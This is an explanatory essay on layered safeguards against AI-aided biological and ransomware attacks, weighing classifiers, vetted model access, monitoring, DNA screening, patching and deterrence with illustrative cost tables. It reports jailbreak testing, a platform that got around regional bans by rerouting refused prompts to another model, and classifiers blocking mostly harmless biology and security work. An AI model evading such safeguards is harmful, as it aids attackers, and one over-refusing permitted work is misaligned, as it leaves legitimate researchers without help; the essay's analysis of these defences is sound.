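Some attackers will get around any safeguard on an AI model, so other measures have to stop them at other steps. Each measure blocks one step and hardly affects people who can complete that step another way. Most measures make an attack harder or riskier for the attacker, which are two of the five aims of situational prevention. A few limit the damage after an attack succeeds.

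### Refusals and classifiers

Refusals and classifiers block attackers when they ask AI for help. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks for misuse and can stop the main model from responding. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's classifiers covered hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy its abilities. An older, less capable model answered the requests they flagged.

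In Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. The company also offered rewards to outsiders who could defeat the safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, a single method that works on almost any request, but AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks nobody can rule out such methods completely. It aims to make them require enough time and resources that it can catch them before they spread.

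A narrow classifier mostly catches novices, who have to ask for help with obviously dangerous steps, but a trained scientist can make the same work look like ordinary research. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. This made the classifier more useful against experts but kept legitimate biologists from getting help.

On average, the classifiers interrupted fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Suppose they interrupt 50,000 sessions in a million, and 50 of the million involve an attacker. Even if they catch every attacker, 999 of every 1,000 interrupted sessions are harmless. In August, Anthropic cut biology interruptions by about 85 per cent, which mostly helped people with everyday health and educational questions. Fable 5 still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists couldn't rely on it.

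Lawful users can switch models as easily as criminals can. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Anthropic's September update was due to cut hacking-related interruptions by roughly 60 per cent for some users.

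### Vetted access to stronger models

Vetting lets a company keep strict safeguards for the public and relax them for people it has checked. Anthropic began doing this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes giving the model to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

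Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said the company knew of no developer with safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong but imprecise safeguards. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to approved users.

In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of vetted access, which replaced Glasswing. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports how often the safeguards blocked a simulated multi-stage attack in Anthropic's test.

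| Access | Who can have it | Attack attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | All, at the first prompt |
| Defense Access | Infrastructure operators, smaller security firms, maintainers of open-source software, researchers who have reported flaws before | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that do authorised penetration testing | None of 50 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks, as many as it did with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions at this level, such as deploying ransomware. Otherwise, it relies on vetting users beforehand and monitoring what they do. Specialized Access, the third level, has the fewest blocks and is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government.

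OpenAI opened its programme to more people from the start. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's release to about 40 organisations. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels: the ordinary model, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and a more permissive version for penetration testers that was no more capable at hacking than the ordinary model. OpenAI also requires its most trusted users to have phishing-resistant logins, since anyone who stole an account would get the same access as its owner.

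Vetting is good at excluding novices because they have no relevant job or record of past work. A malicious professional may have both. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, would probably have passed any check of his credentials. The student hacker in Anthropic's September report who had been an intern at a security company might also pass one in a few years.

Suppose one vetted professional in 10,000 would misuse a model. A programme with 20,000 members would include two such people, and one with 200,000 would include 20. They would have the skill, the equipment and the strongest model. Admitting more defenders would therefore also give more misusers the strongest model, unless the company limits most members' access.

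One way to do that is to give people the model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer never prompts Mythos, so a malicious employee can't ask it to plan an attack. This seems the best answer to the insider problem when a defender's job is routine enough for such a tool. It is much less useful for research, where people don't know in advance what they will need to ask.

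### Monitoring, bans and shared intelligence

Monitoring can catch an attack that no single request reveals. Anthropic keeps all conversations with its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for patterns across many requests. It is developing an option for companies that can't accept the 30-day retention.

Bans interrupt novices, who may have no other good source of help. Bans are less effective against organised groups. Anthropic found some researchers using an outside platform that got around its regional restrictions and automatically sent rejected prompts to another AI model, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

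Anthropic banned the accounts linked to this and similar biology research without being certain that anyone intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that such work can be legitimate and lead to vaccines. The content of a request is often not enough to show who is legitimate, and Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote Anthropic's conclusion that companies will also need "account and institutional signals".

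Companies could learn more by combining what they see. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that connects AI misuse with malicious activity elsewhere. In biology, the warning signs might come from an AI company, a DNA supplier and a government agency. Suppose one customer in a million is planning an attack, and each of three signs is 100 times as common among attackers as among other people. Someone who shows one sign has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attacker, which is too low for anyone to act on, but someone who shows all three has about a 1 in 2 chance.

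That calculation treats the signs as independent, but an honest virologist might show all three in an ordinary week. Pooling would work much better for spotting people with no professional reason for what they are doing, who are mostly novices. It would also require sharing a lot of information about innocent customers.

### DNA screening and control of materials

Screening blocks the purchase of dangerous genetic material. Companies that make DNA to order mostly compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences. Screening should stop many novices and partly skilled people, who depend on commercial suppliers, but a state programme has other options. Active Site gave its participants everything they needed, so its trial can't show how many of them screening would have stopped.

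AI may weaken the lists by designing sequences that work like a known threat without resembling it. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) recounts how researchers demonstrated this gap with protein-design software and then patched it. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* says fixed lists will be insufficient once new organisms are easy to design, but considers that ability well beyond current AI. That assessment is less reassuring now, because Bettelheim and Owens report that a Stanford team used AI in August 2026 to design a virus not found in nature. Those designers were experts, however, and a novice copying a known virus would still need sequences that are on the lists.

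*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) includes two related measures among its priorities: enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment, and checking an order's background records before making the DNA. Checking these records might expose a suspicious order even if the sequence matches nothing on a list. Most customers would face some paperwork and an occasional delay.

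Restricting biological data could hinder science more. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on the subject, worries more about open biological tools and data than about companies' private ones. She proposes giving only legitimate scientists access to the data most open to misuse. As with vetting for AI models, a malicious scientist would still qualify.

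### Faster patching

A patch closes a flaw whatever tool attackers use, so switching to an open-weight model doesn't help them. Patching works best against novices and partly skilled attackers who depend on known flaws. The FortiGate attacker, for example, usually gave up on networks with up-to-date software. Experts may find an unknown flaw or trick an employee instead, but that takes more time.

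AI has made finding flaws much easier, but fixing them has not kept up. Todd reports that Glasswing members found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, more than 33,000 of them serious. Of a separate set of 26,153 findings that Anthropic reported, only 202 (0.8 per cent) were publicly recorded as fixed. The true share is probably higher, since most of the findings had not yet reached the public record. Anthropic (2026) nevertheless conceded in October that Glasswing had not reduced the risk enough.

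One researcher found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 300 flaws discovered by Anthropic or Glasswing members. An organisation that can't fix every flaw could therefore prevent most of the harm by quickly fixing the few that attackers can reach and profit from. Patching takes staff time and sometimes means taking important systems offline, which burdens a small hospital more than a bank. Anthropic now offers free scans to open-source projects and $35 million in credits for work on their security.

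### Warnings and takedowns

Warnings are meant to stop people before their first attack. The British search advertisements about booters seemed to work while they ran, but Vu and colleagues report that similar advertisements elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term results. Many users wrongly believed that booters were legal, and police thought most users were minors, so a warning could tell them something they didn't know. It won't affect an established criminal. Warnings barely inconvenience lawful users, and an AI company could test similar ones in its refusals at little expense.

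Takedowns stop beginners from buying other people's skills, though often not for long. The ransomware group LockBit reappeared a week after a large international police operation. Cutting off payments can also hurt sellers. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters in 2017, the booters' revenue dropped sharply, although they then switched to cryptocurrency.

### Insider-threat programmes

Insider programmes guard against misuse by experts who already have access. A laboratory can require two people to be present for its most dangerous work, keep records of who handled what, and give staff a safe way to report a colleague who worries them. An organisation with vetted access to Mythos could similarly keep logs that the user can't delete and require a second person to approve penetration tests.

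Malicious insiders are too rare for anyone to run a useful trial of these programmes, so the case for them rests on a few incidents and common sense. The programmes also slow down honest staff, and people may hide an illness or personal crisis if they fear losing their access. But they become more important as other measures improve, because attackers who can't get in from outside may recruit an employee, as smugglers seem to have done in Rotterdam.

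### Deterring states

A state programme can hire experts, build laboratories and develop its own AI, so withholding one company's model will only slow it down. The RAND report that ScholarPeer describes sorts potential biological attackers into six profiles, from poorly resourced individuals to states whose research is nearly as advanced as America's. It finds that ideological groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, while states are generally hard to disrupt but fairly easy to deter.

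Suppose a state would gain $G$ from an attack, has a probability $a$ of being identified, and would suffer punishment $P$ if it were. An attack is worthwhile only if

$$G > aP .$$

If better forensic tests raise $a$, the probability of identifying the attacker, from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected punishment doubles even if the threatened punishment stays the same. *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) calls for investment in tracing the source of biological attacks.

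Deterrence also does little about accidents, which one forum author quoted earlier thinks account for most of the risk from state programmes. It has not stopped states from hacking one another to spy. It is most convincing for an attack so destructive that other countries would have to respond.

### Defences that work whoever attacks

Disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments limit an outbreak even when no one knows who caused it. If cases double every five days, detecting the outbreak 20 days sooner means responding when there are a sixteenth as many cases. Backups likewise limit the damage from ransomware, whoever is behind the attack.

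These defences leave attackers no obvious alternative, although an expert might choose a disease that has no vaccine. They may also discourage attacks by making them less rewarding, which is the idea behind the title of *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). The defences are expensive, but they also help during natural outbreaks.

The table gives rough judgements of how well each measure works. "Expert" includes criminal gangs, insiders and states, so some entries distinguish between them.

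| Measure | Step it blocks | Novice | Partly skilled actor | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Getting help from AI | Strong until open-weight models catch up | Moderate | Weak, unless very broad |
| Vetted access | Using the strongest models | Strong | Moderate, since some qualify | Weak against insiders |
| Monitoring, bans and shared intelligence | Using AI over a long period | Strong | Moderate | Weak if the work looks legitimate |
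| DNA screening and material controls | Getting materials | Strong | Moderate | Weak against states |
| Faster patching | Getting into a network | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Warnings | Deciding to start | Moderate if weakly committed | Weak | None |
| Takedowns | Buying other people's skill | Moderate but brief | Weak | Weak against committed sellers |
| Insider programmes | Misusing trusted access | None | Weak | Moderate against insiders |
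| Deterrence | Deciding to attack | Weak | Weak | Strong only against some states |
| Surveillance, vaccines and backups | Turning a success into wide harm | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate, less for new pathogens |

### A procedure for setting priorities

To decide which measures to fund first, start by finding each group's bottleneck, then ask whose bottleneck AI relieves. Next, estimate displacement. Finally, compare the harm prevented with the cost, including the cost to lawful users. If $H_i$ is the expected harm from group $i$, $b_i$ is the share a measure would stop if nobody adapted, and $d_i$ is the share of the stopped harm that returns by another route, then

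$$\text{value for money} = \frac{\sum_i H_i\, b_i\,(1-d_i)}{\text{cost}} .$$

All the numbers in the two examples below are invented to show how the procedure works.

#### A biological attack

Suppose an attack has three steps, and every success does equal harm. Arrows show the change that AI brings.

| Group | Attempts per century | Planning | Getting materials | Laboratory work | Expected successes |
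|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 0.1 → 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.04 → 0.30 |
| Partly skilled | 10 | 0.2 → 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.24 → 1.12 |
| Experts | 1 | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.34 → 0.44 |

AI barely helps novices with their bottleneck, which is laboratory work. The bottleneck for partly skilled people is planning, where AI helps a lot, and they account for about 70 per cent of the successes that AI adds.

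Safeguards on AI models can at most remove the help that AI added. Suppose novices would recover a quarter of that help elsewhere, partly skilled people half and experts nine-tenths. Suppose also that screening and material controls would stop 80 per cent of novices' successes, 60 per cent of partly skilled people's and 20 per cent of experts'. Of the successes stopped, a quarter would still happen by other routes in the first two groups, and half would among experts. Suppose insider programmes would stop 40 per cent of experts' successes, a quarter of which would still happen by other routes. Finally, suppose surveillance and vaccines would cut the harm from every outbreak by 30 per cent, counted in the table as preventing 30 per cent of successes.

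| Measure | Successes prevented per century | Annual cost | Prevented per $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening and material controls | 0.73 | $100 million | 0.73 |
| Safeguards on AI models | 0.65 | $200 million | 0.32 |
| Insider programmes | 0.13 | $50 million | 0.26 |
| Surveillance and vaccines | 0.56 | $1 billion | 0.06 |

Screening comes first because it blocks a step that AI doesn't help with. Surveillance and vaccines look like poor value only because the table leaves out natural disease. If natural outbreaks do ten times as much harm as attacks, and the same defences work equally well against both, the figure for surveillance and vaccines rises from 0.06 to 0.61, which moves them up to second place.

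The order also depends on how much harm experts do. If an expert's attack is ten times as harmful as anyone else's, insider programmes come first, with a score of 2.6 against 1.1 for screening. People who accept every other number will therefore still disagree about what to fund if they disagree about whether experts would release something much worse than novices could.

The measures' values can't be added together, because two measures may stop the same attacker. Once screening is in place, safeguards on AI models prevent only 0.33 further successes per century, about half as many as they would without screening. A government should recalculate the value of the remaining measures after each choice.

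#### Ransomware

Ransomware attacks are common, so the example counts a year's attempts and measures harm in money.

| Group | Attempts a year | Getting in | Finishing the attack | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 1% → 4% | 5% | $0.2 million | $1 million → $4 million |
| Partly skilled | 5,000 | 4% → 10% | 20% | $0.5 million | $20 million → $50 million |
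| Established gangs | 5,000 → 10,000 | 10% | 40% | $1 million | $200 million → $400 million |

AI makes novices four times as likely to succeed. It doesn't raise gangs' success rate, but staff time had limited how many attacks they could attempt, and AI lets the same people attempt twice as many. Gangs account for 86 per cent of the harm that AI adds.

Suppose attackers recover the same shares of AI's help as in the biological example. Faster patching would prevent 70, 60 and 40 per cent of the harm the three groups cause, but 10, 25 and 50 per cent of the prevented harm would return as attackers found other ways in. Backups would prevent 40 per cent of the harm each group causes, but 25 per cent of the prevented harm would return because attackers would threaten to publish stolen files instead. Warnings would prevent 30 per cent of the harm novices cause.

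| Measure | Harm prevented a year | Annual cost | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings to beginners | $1.2 million | $0.1 million | $12 |
| Backups | $136 million | $40 million | $3.40 |
| Faster patching | $105 million | $50 million | $2.10 |
| Safeguards on AI models | $37 million | $25 million | $1.50 |

Warnings prevent the most harm for the money, but they prevent less than 1 per cent of the total, and spending ten times as much on them wouldn't prevent ten times as much. They are worth funding straight away, but most of the money should go to backups and patching. Safeguards still save more than they cost, but they come last because the gangs that do most of the harm are also the most able to use other models.

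### The disagreement over priorities

After their hacking trial, Aguirre and colleagues advised AI companies to "prevent enabling new would-be attackers" while continuing to develop advanced hacking abilities. This fits their finding that AI helped novices most at the start, and safeguards are best at stopping novices. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who similarly thought AI's main biological threat was that it lowers the barrier for less skilled people and states.

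But new attackers may do only a small part of the harm. In the ransomware example, a company that followed RAND's advice perfectly would barely reduce the gangs' extra $200 million. The advice is more persuasive for fake sexual images, where people without skills do most of the harm, and for biology if partly skilled people count as new attackers.

Others want companies' safety thresholds to be based on how much AI helps experts, which could give an earlier warning. But reaching a threshold usually triggers stronger safeguards, and experts can most easily manage without the model. Reaching an expert threshold is therefore a better reason to start work on insider programmes, attribution and vaccines, some of which take years, than to rely on refusals. A very broad classifier can still keep a model's newest abilities from experts until open-weight models have them too.

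RAND's biological report proposes nine layered defences that manage information, restrict materials, detect misuse and deter attackers, since no single one works against everybody. If each of three defences independently stops 70 per cent of attackers, only 2.7 per cent get past all three ($0.3^3$). But if the same skilled people can get past every one, 30 per cent still succeed. Layers therefore work much better if they fail for different reasons. A forged professional identity might get someone both a stronger model and a DNA order, but it won't make a vaccine fail. ScholarPeer notes that some of the nine defences weaken if the United States acts alone, and that the hardest would take more than four years to build.

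The objection to all these restrictions is that they slow the people trying to protect others. Anthropic's general models block most security work, and applications for Red Team Access take a few weeks to review, which is too long for a small hospital under attack. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that researchers also complained when Fable 5 sent their biology and security questions to an older model.

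Companies reply that vetted access gives defenders what they need. By November 30, verified security teams in the American public sector could use Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Biologists can apply to a separate programme. In security, the backlog of unfixed flaws suggests that many defenders need staff and money for repairs more than they need a less restricted model. The objection is harder to answer in biology, where a blocked question may delay useful research and there is no equivalent of a security service that returns only a patch. Nobody has measured how much research the safeguards have delayed, so any estimate of their downside is still largely a guess.
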